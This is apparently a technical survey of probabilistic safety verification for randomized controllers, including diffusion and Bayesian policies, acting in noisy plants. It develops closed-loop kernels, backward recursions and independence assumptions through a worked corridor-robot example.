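# Safety bounds for randomized controllers in noisy environments

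## Controllers and plants that both behave randomly

A feedback controller is a rule that takes the condition of a system and returns a command to steer it. The system is called the plant, and may be a physical or simulated heated room, car or robot arm, for example. Control engineers have long modelled plants as partly random, because weather, friction and the people who use a machine all disturb it in ways that no model predicts exactly. Controllers trained by machine learning are often random too, and may return different commands in the same situation. A safety bound for a controller and its plant is a guaranteed figure for the probability that the plant reaches its goal without first entering a dangerous condition.

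The usual model runs in discrete steps, $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ At step $k$ the plant has a state $x_k$, a list of numbers (position and speed, say) that contains everything the model needs to predict what happens next. The controller turns the state into an action $u_k$, and the plant moves to

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

Here $f$ is the plant's law of motion and $w_k$ is the plant noise, the random disturbance acting on it at each step. The target set $X_T$ contains the states that count as success, the unsafe set $X_U$ contains the states to avoid, and the horizon $N$ is the number of steps available. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) sets up the problem this way for a deterministic controller, which always returns the same action for a given state and step. A stochastic policy ("policy" is the machine-learning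 word for a controller) instead samples its action from a probability distribution that depends on the state. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) uses the term Markov policy for a controller whose action, random or not, depends on the past only through the current state.

### Three sources of chance

The survey by Lavaei and colleagues also includes an everyday example of plant noise, the temperature of a room with outdoor air at −1 °C and a heater at 50 °C. At each step, a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C represents the weather and the occupants' habits. Even a deterministic thermostat would produce a different temperature curve every day.

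Action noise, written $e$, is the random part of a sampled action. Robots that learn from human demonstrations now routinely produce it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes how diffusion policies and vision-language-action models (large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements) generate each new action by transforming a sample of random noise, in several passes, into something that resembles the demonstrations. *ActionCache* (2026) describes this design as common among recent vision-language-action models, and *ScaleVLA* (2026), which scales such models to 552 billion parameters, starts from Gaussian noise and needs four passes. Such a robot may therefore reach for the same cup along two different paths on two attempts. The output is usually a chunk, a short sequence of actions, so one draw of noise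 affects several steps in a row.

Weight uncertainty is uncertainty in the controller's parameters, as in a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, imagine such a network steering a car towards an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the distribution corresponds to swerving left and half to swerving right. Either swerve would avoid the obstacle, but a controller that takes the average steers straight at it. The controller in their experiments still executes one deterministic decision, and the spread of the weights only measures confidence in that decision. The behaviour itself becomes random when the controller samples a set of weights and computes the action with them, as in *Infinite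 Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* by Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021).

How often the random draw happens determines how long an unlucky draw lasts. The algorithm in *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution over whole controllers and draws one to use for the entire run, so an unlucky draw lasts the entire run too. Mass and friction differ from plant to plant but stay fixed during a run, while fresh disturbances arrive at every step. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) instead redraws the network's weights at every step, so an unlucky draw lasts only one step, although the network there is a model of the plant and the controller is deterministic.

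### Why a trained controller is random at all

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) give several reasons for randomizing a policy. The policy has to try different actions while it learns, and it may have to trade off several objectives. Randomizing is also a convenient way to learn continuous actions, and it helps when the controller cannot see the full state.

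That last reason is the only strong one after training has ended. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two states look identical to the controller, but the right action in one is wrong in the other. A deterministic controller without memory must take the same action in both and can get stuck, while one that picks randomly between the two actions eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

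The case for randomizing is much weaker when the controller sees the full state. Wicker and colleagues consider only deterministic controllers because, in their setting, no randomized controller can achieve a higher probability of success. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* that the common practice is to train a stochastic policy and then deploy its deterministic version, since random controllers do poorly on robustness, safety and traceability. A follow-up, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), tests this practice by training policies with noise variances from 0.01 to 1, setting the noise to zero, and measuring how performance and cost change. The noise in a diffusion policy can't be turned off in a comparable way, because the network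 makes the action from the noise sample. A safety analysis of robots that use such policies therefore has to account for randomness in deployment.

### The reach-avoid probability

For a run that starts in state $x_0$, the reach-avoid probability is

$$P(x_0) = \Pr\big[\,x_k \in X_T \text{ for some } k \le N, \text{ and } x_j \notin X_U \text{ for all } j < k\,\big],$$

where the target set lies outside the unsafe set. In words: the plant reaches the target within the time available and touches nothing unsafe before then. The horizon may also be infinite. With an empty unsafe set the definition reduces to plain reachability. Plain safety is a special case too: add a clock to the state, and let "the clock shows $N$ and the state is safe" be the target.

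A backward recursion over the steps gives $P(x_0)$ exactly in principle, but its integrals rarely have a closed form. Analysts therefore look for a sound lower bound, which is a number $L$ with a proof that $P(x_0) \ge L$ for every permitted starting state. Zero is always a sound lower bound, so the difficulty is getting $L$ close to the true value. Some methods, such as Bacci and Parker's, instead compute a sound upper bound on the probability of entering a failure state. If the only requirement is to avoid failure, one minus this upper bound is a lower bound on $P(x_0)$. This no longer holds if the system must also reach a target, because a run can stay safe and still run out of time.

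A proved bound also differs from an estimate. Michelmore and colleagues estimate safety by simulating many drives and counting the safe ones. Their sample-size formula guarantees an error of at most $\theta$, except with probability $\gamma$, after more than $\ln(2/\gamma)/(2\theta^2)$ simulated runs. For an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, that comes to 26,492 runs. This method requires only a simulator of the plant, but it still has a 1% chance of drawing a misleading sample. A sound lower bound has no such chance of error as long as the model is right.

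Neither kind of figure guarantees that the system succeeds in every possible run. Lechner and colleagues want that stronger property, which they call sure safety. They reasonably argue that a 99.9% guarantee is too weak when millions of cars are on the road, since it allows about a thousand failures in a million drives. A higher probability would partly answer this objection. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, verify reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999%, which allows about one failure in a million drives.

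Sure safety is also often impossible. A Gaussian draw can be arbitrarily large, so under Gaussian plant noise there may be no bounded region that contains every run. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) therefore defines safety probabilistically. Gaussian weights in the controller also typically leave a small but positive chance of an unsafe action. Lechner and colleagues remove this chance by making the controller reject any sampled weights outside a set they have proved safe. This is enough for sure safety because their plant has no noise of its own.

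A guarantee with probability 1 is slightly weaker than a guarantee for every run. The coin-tossing controller above reaches its goal with probability 1, but an endless series of wrong tosses is still possible.

### Random quantities and quantities with only a range

A nondeterministic quantity has a set of possible values but, unlike a random quantity, no probabilities attached to them. Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. Pushing the car repeatedly with the same force produces a slightly different speed each time, and a probability distribution describes that variation well. But if the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1050 kg, there is no basis for treating 1000 kg as more likely than 1049 kg, and even assuming a uniform distribution adds information that nobody has.

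A bound averages over the random quantities, so a harmful value counts only in proportion to its probability, and takes the worst case over the nondeterministic ones. Liu and colleagues model both random noise and a bounded, nondeterministic disturbance. Their definition requires the state to stay in the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the noise, for every sequence of values the disturbance might take. The starting state in a reach-avoid guarantee is usually nondeterministic as well, since the bound has to hold from every permitted start. Luo and colleagues make it random, so their guarantee is about an average over starts.

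A toy case shows how much the choice matters. Two pushes act on a system, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the system fails only if both are $+1$.

| First push | Second push | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| fair coin | separate fair coin | 3/4 |
| fair coin | range only | 1/2 |
| range only | range only | 0 |

The possible values are the same in all three rows, and only the probabilities have been dropped. Dropping them is legitimate but wasteful. Analysts do this when they replace random noise with a bounded input whose range contains the noise with high probability, then solve a worst-case problem. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) calls this approach prevalent. However, assuming a distribution when only a range is known can produce a false guarantee.

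The motion of people near a robot is a practical example of a range. Römer and colleagues assume limits on how fast a person can move and accelerate, without assigning probabilities to the motions within those limits. Their safety filter brakes whenever one of these motions could lead to a forbidden contact. The robot's actions are random, but the filter checks each chunk of actions after the policy samples it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the policy's distribution.

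A lack of knowledge does not by itself determine which kind a quantity is. Uncertainty about a network's weights comes from a lack of data, much like uncertainty about the car's mass, but Bayesian training assigns the weights a distribution. If the network models the plant, that distribution may be wrong about the world, and Wicker and colleagues note that their results hold only relative to the distribution that training produced. When a controller samples its weights or actions from a distribution specified in its own software, those probabilities are correct by construction, even if the network was badly trained for its task. The probabilities assigned to plant noise may be wrong, because they are always a claim about the world.

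### The running example

The smallest system with both kinds of noise has a single number as its state. Let $x$ be the sideways distance, in metres, of a robot from the centre line of a corridor. The plant and the controller are

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad u = -0.5x + e,$$

where $x'$ is the state one step later. The controller tries to remove half of the offset at each step, and its sampling adds the action noise $e$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

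$$x' = 0.5x + e + w.$$

Both $e$ and $w$ are Gaussian with mean zero, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, and each takes a fresh value at every step. The system is safe while $x$ stays between −1.5 and 1.5. There is no target to reach, so the quantity to bound is the probability that $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$ all lie in that interval. (Uncertain weights could make the factor −0.5 random too, and the resulting disturbance would then grow with the offset. The example keeps to the simpler additive noise.)

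Without noise, an offset of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75, then to 0.375, and the robot never leaves the corridor. With Gaussian noise, no starting position guarantees safety. The chance of leaving at the next step is smallest when the robot is exactly in the centre, but even there it is positive, so the probability of staying inside for $N$ steps falls to zero as $N$ grows. Similarly, *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) guarantees safety for all time when disturbances are bounded, but only a probability of safety over a finite horizon when they are not.

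Much of the work above handles only one of the two sources of randomness in this example. The method of Mazouz and colleagues handles $w$ but assumes a deterministic controller. Bacci and Parker, and Lechner and colleagues, allow a random controller but assume no noise in the environment. Luo and colleagues include both a randomly drawn controller and plant disturbances, but they bound the expected cost, which can be acceptable even if some runs end in the wall. Studying each noise separately is not enough either. From the centre of the corridor, $e = 0.8$ or $w = 0.8$ alone is harmless, but both in the same step put the robot at 1.6, outside the safe interval. What can be guaranteed when $e$ and $w$ act together?

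## Combining the controller and the plant into one transition law

When $e$ and $w$ act together, the robot's next position still has a single probability distribution, which depends only on the robot's current position. An analyst who has computed this distribution no longer needs to model the controller separately. The robot's motion is then a random process with no actions, and a backward recursion gives its reach-avoid probability.

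### Two kernels

A transition kernel assigns a probability distribution to every point of some space. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, uses the weather as a toy example. After a good day the next day is good with probability 0.8, and after a bad day with probability 0.4. A forecast for two days ahead averages over the day in between: starting from a good day, it is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72$. (On continuous spaces a kernel must also satisfy a measurability condition, which makes such averages well defined.)

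A controller and a plant combine in much the same way, with the action in the middle. The policy kernel $\pi(du \mid x)$ is the distribution of the action in state $x$. Deterministic controllers are a special case: in Li and Guo (2025), *Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles*, they are the kernels that put all their probability on one action. The plant kernel $T(B \mid x, u)$ is the probability that the next state lands in a set $B$ after action $u$ in state $x$. If the plant noise has distribution $\mu$, then

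$$T(B \mid x,u) = \mu\big(\{w : f(x,u,w) \in B\}\big).$$

In the corridor example, the policy kernel is Gaussian with mean $-0.5x$ and variance 0.09, and the plant kernel is Gaussian with mean $x+u$ and variance 0.16.

The weather forecast needed only yesterday's weather, whereas the plant responds to both the state and the action. So the analyst first forms the joint distribution of action and next state, $\pi(du \mid x)\,T(dx' \mid x,u)$, and then integrates the action out. The result is the closed-loop kernel $K$:

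$$
\begin{aligned}
K(B \mid x) &= \Pr[\,x' \in B \mid x\,] \\
&= \int \Pr[\,f(x,u,w) \in B \mid x,u\,]\;\pi(du \mid x) && \text{total probability} \\
&= \int \mu\big(\{w : f(x,u,w) \in B\}\big)\;\pi(du \mid x) && \textbf{conditional independence} \\
&= \int T(B \mid x,u)\;\pi(du \mid x) && \text{definition of } T.
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the third line makes an assumption about how the controller and the plant noise are related. The probability in the second line is conditional on the state and the action, and replacing it with $\mu$ is correct only if, given the state, the sampled action carries no information about the noise. This condition would fail, for example, if a gust pushed the robot and also shook the sensor that the controller uses to choose its action.

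The controller and the plant can be combined this way even when the plant has no noise. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) applies a randomized policy to a plant described by a difference equation, and the closed loop is again a random process with its own transition kernel.

Equivalently, we can write the sampled action as a function of the state and a random seed, then treat the seed and $w$ as one longer noise vector. This turns a random controller into a deterministic rule inside a noisier plant. Some methods built for deterministic controllers then apply directly, provided that the longer noise vector meets their conditions. For example, Badings and colleagues assume bounded noise in their work on logarithmic certificates, which rules out a Gaussian seed unless it is truncated.

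### One step in the corridor

For the robot at the centre of the corridor, the integral has an exact answer. From $x=0$ the next position is $x' = e + w$. The sum of two independent Gaussians is Gaussian, and the variances add:

$$0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.25,$$

so the combined standard deviation is 0.5. The walls at ±1.5 are three standard deviations away, and the probability of being inside the corridor after one step is about 0.9973.

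Analyzing $e$ and $w$ separately would greatly understate the risk. With $e$ alone, the probability of leaving the corridor in this step is below one in a million, and with $w$ alone it is about 0.00018. With both, it is 0.0027, roughly fifteen times the sum of the two separate probabilities.

For any position $x$, $K(\cdot \mid x)$ is a Gaussian with mean $0.5x$ and variance 0.25. The chance of a safe next step falls to 0.977 at $x=1$ and to 0.933 at the wall.

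### Uncertain weights as a third integral

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the controller's network and $q$ for their distribution, and suppose the controller draws new weights at every step. For each $\theta$ there is a policy kernel $\pi_\theta$. The controller as a whole has the average of these kernels, $\pi(du \mid x) = \int \pi_\theta(du \mid x)\,q(d\theta)$. Putting this into the closed-loop kernel gives

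$$K(B \mid x) = \int\!\!\int\!\!\int \mathbf{1}_B\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\;\mu(dw)\;\pi_\theta(du \mid x)\;q(d\theta),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B$ is 1 for points in $B$ and 0 elsewhere. The innermost integral averages over the plant noise, the next over the sampled action, and the outermost over the weights. The independence assumption now covers the weights too: given the state, neither the draw of $\theta$ nor the draw of the action may carry information about $w$.

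Some controllers need only two of the integrals. In the Bayesian networks of Lechner and colleagues, the weights fully determine the action, so the middle integral reduces to a single value and all of the policy's randomness comes from $q$. A network with random weights that also samples its action from a Gaussian around its output needs all three.

The integrand is never negative, so the order of integration doesn't affect the answer, but it can greatly affect how hard the integral is to compute. For a network that models the plant, Wicker and colleagues move the integral over weights to the outside, because once the weights are fixed, the inner integral is the probability that a Gaussian lands in a given set. The same exchange works when the weights belong to the controller.

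In the corridor, weight uncertainty might mean a random gain. Suppose the controller returns $u = -gx + e$, where $g$ is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, drawn afresh at each step and independent of both noises. Then

$$x' = (1-g)\,x + e + w,$$

which has mean $0.5x$ as before, but variance $0.25 + 0.01x^2$. At $x=1$ the variance is 0.26. At the centre the random gain has no effect at all, since it multiplies zero, and near the walls it does the most damage: from $x = 1.5$ the chance of a safe next step drops from 0.933 to 0.925.

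Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) give the general form for noise that is a random linear function of the state in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. The action's standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sum_i (\sigma_i x_i)^2}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the random coefficient on the $i$-th entry of the state. With one entry, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $x = 1$, the variance is the extra 0.01. An analysis that assumed a fixed variance for the controller's noise would be wrong near the walls unless it used the largest variance in the corridor.

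The random gain also means that the distribution of positions after the first step has no simple formula. The position two steps ahead contains a product of two random gains, and a product of Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. The kernel $K$ is still exact.

### Why the actions cannot be averaged first

It is tempting to take a shortcut here, replacing the random action with its mean $\bar u$ and then analysing a deterministic controller. But the closed-loop kernel averages probabilities of outcomes, and in general

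$$\int T(B \mid x,u)\;\pi(du \mid x) \;\neq\; T(B \mid x, \bar u).$$

The two sides are guaranteed to be equal if $T(B \mid x,u)$ is linear in $u$ over the actions the policy uses, but it rarely is.

Sampling an action and taking the mean action can give very different probabilities of safety. For example, a car may swerve left or right around an obstacle with equal probability, but hit it if it averages the two. Suppose the obstacle extends half a metre to each side of the car's path, each swerve shifts the car by one metre, and the plant adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A swerve fails only if the noise pushes the car back by at least five standard deviations, so the sampling controller passes safely with probability 0.9999997. The mean action passes with a probability of about 0.0000006.

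In this case the shortcut gives a figure that is far too low but still valid as a lower bound. It can also give a figure that is too high, which is a false guarantee. In the corridor, averaging out the action noise sets $e$ to zero and leaves only $w$, so the one-step safe probability from the centre comes out at 0.9998 instead of 0.9973. Anyone who verifies the deterministic version of a trained policy and then deploys the sampling version makes the same mistake.

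### From one step to a whole run

Chaining the closed-loop kernel gives the joint distribution of all the states in a run from $x_0$:

$$\Pr(dx_1, \dots, dx_N \mid x_0) = K(dx_1 \mid x_0)\,K(dx_2 \mid x_1)\cdots K(dx_N \mid x_{N-1}).$$

This product is enough for a finite horizon. An infinite horizon requires a theorem, because an event such as "the robot reaches the target eventually" involves infinitely many steps. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, for any sequence of one-step kernels, exactly one probability law over infinite trajectories agrees with the finite products. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses this theorem to build the law of a controlled process from a distribution for the first state, the policy's action probabilities and the plant's transition probabilities.

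*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes a computer-checked proof. It begins with events that concern only finitely many steps, where the products already give consistent probabilities. The proof must then show that no probability is lost in the limit. Specifically, if every event in a shrinking sequence has probability at least some $\epsilon > 0$, then some trajectory must belong to all of them. The proof constructs this trajectory one state at a time. There is a first state $x_1$ from which every event still has conditional probability at least $\epsilon$. Given $x_1$, there is an $x_2$ with the same property, and so on. The resulting trajectory lies in every event of the sequence. A standard extension theorem then extends the probabilities to events that depend on infinitely many steps.

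The theorem holds for any state space and allows each kernel to depend on the entire past. A controller with memory therefore still has a well-defined law over runs, even though $K(\cdot \mid x)$ no longer describes it.

### The backward recursion

For a finite horizon, let $V_k(x)$ be the probability that the plant, in state $x$ at step $k$, reaches the target by step $N$ without first entering the unsafe set. Let $S$ be the set of states that are in neither the target set nor the unsafe set. At the last step only the target counts, so $V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_{X_T}(x)$. For earlier steps,

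$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_{X_T}(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x) \int\!\!\int\!\!\int V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\;\mu(dw)\;\pi_\theta(du \mid x)\;q(d\theta).$$

The value is 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set. Everywhere else, it is the expected value at the plant's next state. After $N$ rounds, $V_0(x_0)$ equals the reach-avoid probability $P(x_0)$.

*Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (Haesaert, Babuska and Abate, 2014) gives an equivalent recursion for policies that return one action per state. The recursion also applies to random controllers, with $K$ as the transition kernel, because it relies only on an expectation over the next state.

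Averaging over the controller leaves the reach-avoid probability exactly the same. The joint law of a run includes every $\theta_k$ and $u_k$, but the reach-avoid event depends only on the states. Each pair $(\theta_k, u_k)$ appears only in the factor for step $k$, and integrating it out of that factor leaves $K(dx_{k+1} \mid x_k)$. Doing this at every step gives the product of closed-loop kernels above. If the requirement also involves actions, such as a limit on motor force, the argument no longer applies directly, and the analyst has to include the latest action in the state.

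Randomizing can't raise the best achievable reach-avoid probability when the controller sees the full state, because the integral over $u$ in the recursion is an average, which never exceeds the largest value being averaged. Haesaert and colleagues obtain the optimal policy by replacing the expectation under a fixed policy with a maximum over actions.

The corridor, where the only requirement is to stay inside, fits the variant in Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2017), *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods*, where the plant must stay safe until the last step and be in the target at that step. With the corridor itself as the target, $V_N$ is 1 inside and 0 outside, and the first round of the recursion gives

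$$V_{N-1}(x) = \Phi(3-x) - \Phi(-3-x) \quad \text{for } |x| \le 1.5,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At $x=0$ this is the 0.9973 from before.

The next round must integrate this function against a Gaussian over the corridor, and that integral has no closed form (finite abstractions are one way to continue). Computed numerically, the probability of two safe steps from the centre is about 0.990. Squaring 0.9973 gives 0.995, which is too high because the robot is hardly ever exactly at the centre when the second step begins.

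### When one weight draw lasts a whole run

Everything so far assumes that the controller draws new weights at each step, but many controllers don't. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) perturb a policy's weights at the start of an episode and keep them fixed for the rest of it, so the robot takes the same action whenever it returns to the same state. With ordinary action noise, it would almost certainly take a different one.

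Raffin and colleagues make the interval between noise draws adjustable, from every step to once per episode. When they ran a tendon-driven robot with fresh noise at every step, they had to stop the experiment early because the rapid changes in the command were damaging the tendons.

If the weights last for the whole run, the current position no longer contains everything needed to predict the next one. Earlier movements reveal something about which weights the controller drew, and the weights affect what comes next. The remedy is to make the weights part of the state. The pair $(x, \theta)$ evolves by a kernel in which $x$ moves according to

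$$K_\theta(B \mid x) = \int T(B \mid x,u)\,\pi_\theta(du \mid x)$$

and $\theta$ stays where it is. The recursion then runs separately for each $\theta$, with only two integrals inside it:

$$V_k^\theta(x) = \mathbf{1}_{X_T}(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}^\theta(x')\,K_\theta(dx' \mid x), \qquad P(x_0) = \int V_0^\theta(x_0)\;q(d\theta).$$

The average over weights now applies once, to the probabilities of complete runs, rather than at each step. Intermediate schedules work similarly. If the controller redraws the weights every eight steps, the state includes the current weights and a counter. If a policy outputs chunks of actions, the state includes the actions the robot has yet to execute.

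The difference can be large. Suppose that 90% of the possible weights are good and survive each step with probability 0.999, while the other 10% survive each step with probability 0.9, wherever the robot happens to be. Over 20 steps,

$$\text{held: } \; 0.9 \times 0.999^{20} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.894,$$

$$\text{fresh: } \; (0.9 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.9)^{20} = 0.9891^{20} \approx 0.803.$$

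The figures are equal for a single step, but over 100 steps they are 0.814 and 0.334. A certificate of 0.894 would be false for a controller that redraws its weights at each step, even though every number in it came from a correct model of the network.

Jensen's inequality explains the gap. If a run with weights $\theta$ survives each step with probability $s(\theta)$, then it survives all $N$ steps with probability $\mathbb{E}[s^N]$ when the weights are held and $(\mathbb{E}[s])^N$ when they are redrawn at each step. Because $s \mapsto s^N$ is convex, the first probability is at least as large as the second. Holding the weights concentrates the failures in a few bad runs. Most runs with bad weights end early, and by step 20 only about 1.4% of the surviving runs have bad weights. With fresh draws, every run faces the 10% risk again at every step.

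This ordering depends on survival having the same probability in every state, and it can reverse when the state matters. Let a robot move by $x' = x + \theta$, where $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let it be safe while $|x| \le 2$. Starting from 0 with a held draw, it marches in one direction and is at 3 or −3 after three steps, so it always fails. With fresh draws it fails only if all three moves go the same way, and it stays safe with probability 3/4. Fresh errors can cancel, while a held error accumulates. (Raffin and colleagues count such cancellation as a drawback, since their aim is for the robot to explore.)

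The answer sometimes depends on which probability we ask about. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) analyse an infinite-horizon system in which the controller can wait or make an attempt. For one value of their parameter, an attempt reaches the target with probability 0.08, ends in the unsafe set with probability 0.02, and otherwise changes nothing.

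| Controller | Reaches the target | Enters the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| at every step, attempts with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| decides once, with probability 0.8, to attempt at every step, and otherwise always waits | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Fresh draws give a higher chance than the single draw of both reaching the target and entering the unsafe set. If the chance of entering the unsafe set must be at most 0.16, a controller that makes fresh draws with the same action probabilities at every step can only wait forever, because any positive chance of attempting eventually leads to the result in the first row. It then reaches the target with probability zero, against 0.64 for the single draw. Omidi and colleagues prove that this gap can come arbitrarily close to 1. Randomizing helps here, despite the argument about averages and maxima, because the controller has to limit one probability while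 maximizing another.

A controller can get the benefit of a single draw without remembering it if its action probabilities can change over time. In the example, it would attempt with probability 0.8 at the start, 0.58 after ten steps and 0.33 after twenty, as long as it is still waiting for an outcome. Each figure is the probability that a run of the second controller, if still undecided at that step, is an attempting run. More generally, Li and Guo prove that for any randomized policy with memory, there is a policy that uses only the current state and the step number and has the same reach-avoid probability. Their construction conditions on the starting state, so a different start may require a different substitute. Using the substitute also doesn't reduce a verifier's work, because computing its action probabilities still requires tracking the held weights.

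## Independence between controller randomness and plant noise

The closed-loop kernel for the corridor adds the variances of $e$ and $w$, which is correct only if the two noises are independent. Papers often state this requirement as i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), but a random controller in a noisy plant needs three different kinds of independence, and a system can have one without the others.

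### What each assumption is for

The closed-loop kernel relies on same-step independence, which means that, given the current state, the sampled action is independent of the plant noise at that step. If this condition fails, the one-step probabilities and everything computed from them are wrong.

Independence over time means that the draws at one step carry no information about the draws at any other. It lets the analyst multiply one-step kernels to get the distribution of the whole run, and use a value $V_{k+1}(x)$ that depends on the plant's state but not on its history. Without it, the probability for ten steps can be badly wrong even when the probability for the first step is exact.

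Weight independence means that the drawn weights $\theta$ carry no information about the plant noise during the run. It matters when the controller keeps one draw for many steps, because the separate recursions for each $\theta$ all use the same noise law $\mu$. If the noise tends to be worse for some weights than for others, each $\theta$ needs its own noise law. If the controller redraws its weights at every step, this assumption is unnecessary, because the weights affect the plant only through the action, which same-step independence already covers.

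*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) and *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) both assume a disturbance vector that is i.i.d. from step to step. This assumption does not restrict how the vector's entries depend on each other within a step. An analyst can therefore stack the controller's random seed and the plant noise into one such vector even if the two are dependent, as long as the analysis uses their true joint law. Multiplying the separate laws of the seed and the noise to get that joint law assumes that the two are independent within each step.

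### One step from the centre

From $x=0$ the robot's next position is $e+w$. If the two noises have correlation $\rho$, its variance is

$$0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 2\rho\,(0.3)(0.4) = 0.25 + 0.24\rho.$$

In every row of the following table, $e$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3 and $w$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.4. The rows differ only in the joint distribution of $e$ and $w$.

| Joint behaviour | Standard deviation of $e+w$ | Probability of a safe step |
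|---|---|---|
| perfect negative correlation, $e=-0.75w$ | 0.1 | almost exactly 1 |
| independent | 0.5 | 0.9973 |
| uncorrelated, but always equally extreme | 0.5 | 0.984 |
| perfect positive correlation, $e=0.75w$ | 0.7 | 0.968 |
| worst joint law | not fixed | 0.9365 |

A controller that measures the disturbance before acting can produce the perfect negative correlation. Suppose it reads $w$ and cancels three quarters of it, so that $u=-0.5x-0.75w$. Someone who sees only the logged actions would find "action noise" with a standard deviation of 0.3, as before, but the robot now moves by $x'=0.5x+0.25w$. If an engineer gets the sign of the correction wrong, the correlation becomes perfectly positive. An analyst who assumes independence reports 0.9973 in both cases, which is needlessly low for the first controller and a false guarantee for the second. The remedy is to let the policy depend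 on the measured disturbance:

$$K(B \mid x) = \int\!\!\int \mathbf{1}_B\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\;\pi(du \mid x,w)\;\mu(dw).$$

This kernel is exact. (If the environment instead reacts to the sampled action, the noise law has to depend on the action.)

A simulator can produce perfect positive correlation by accident. Suppose the code uses separate random number generators for the controller and the plant but gives both the same seed. Both generators then return the same Gaussian numbers $z$, so the noises are $0.3z$ and $0.4z$, and the simulated robot survives its first step with probability 0.968. If the controller's code subtracts its noise instead of adding it, the robot almost always survives that step. Neither result is correct for a real robot whose noises are independent.

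Using a single seed for the controller and the plant noise does not by itself make them dependent. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, point out that one number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 can generate two independent quantities, one from its odd-numbered decimal digits and the other from its even-numbered digits. Dependence arises when both quantities use the same digits.

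Reused random numbers can also break weight independence while leaving the other two assumptions intact. Suppose the random gain $g = 0.5 + 0.1z$ is drawn once for the run, and the simulator resets its generator between drawing the weights and drawing the plant noise. The first disturbance is then $0.4z$ with the same $z$, although the disturbances are still independent of one another and of $e$. A high $z$ strengthens the correction and pushes the robot to the right. The first step is safe with probability 0.973 at the right wall, where these effects partly cancel, and 0.884 at the left wall, where they add up. With independent draws, the probability is 0.925 at either wall.

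The middle row of the table shows that uncorrelated noises can still be dependent. Let $e=0.3z$, and let a fair coin decide whether $w$ is $0.4z$ or $-0.4z$. Both noises are Gaussian and their correlation is zero, but the next position is $0.7z$ half the time and $-0.1z$ the other half. The robot leaves the corridor with probability 0.016, six times the probability for independent noises.

### No assumption about dependence

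Splitting the margin of 1.5 between the two noises gives a safety bound that holds for every joint distribution. A split in proportion to their standard deviations gives 0.643 to $e$ and 0.857 to $w$. The robot can leave the corridor only if at least one noise exceeds its share. Each does so with probability 0.032, so the probability that at least one does is no more than the sum, 0.064. The step is therefore safe with probability at least $1-0.064=0.936$. The best split, about 0.67 and 0.83, raises this bound to 0.9365.

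This bound is the best possible given only the separate distributions of $e$ and $w$. Puccetti and Wang call the set of all joint distributions with given individual distributions the Fréchet class, and one member of that class attains the bound. It pairs the highest 3.2% of the values of $e$ with the highest 3.2% of the values of $w$ in reverse order, so that the largest $e$ goes with the smallest $w$ in the group and every pair adds up to at least 1.5. It pairs the lowest values in the same way, and the robot leaves the corridor in 6.3% of cases.

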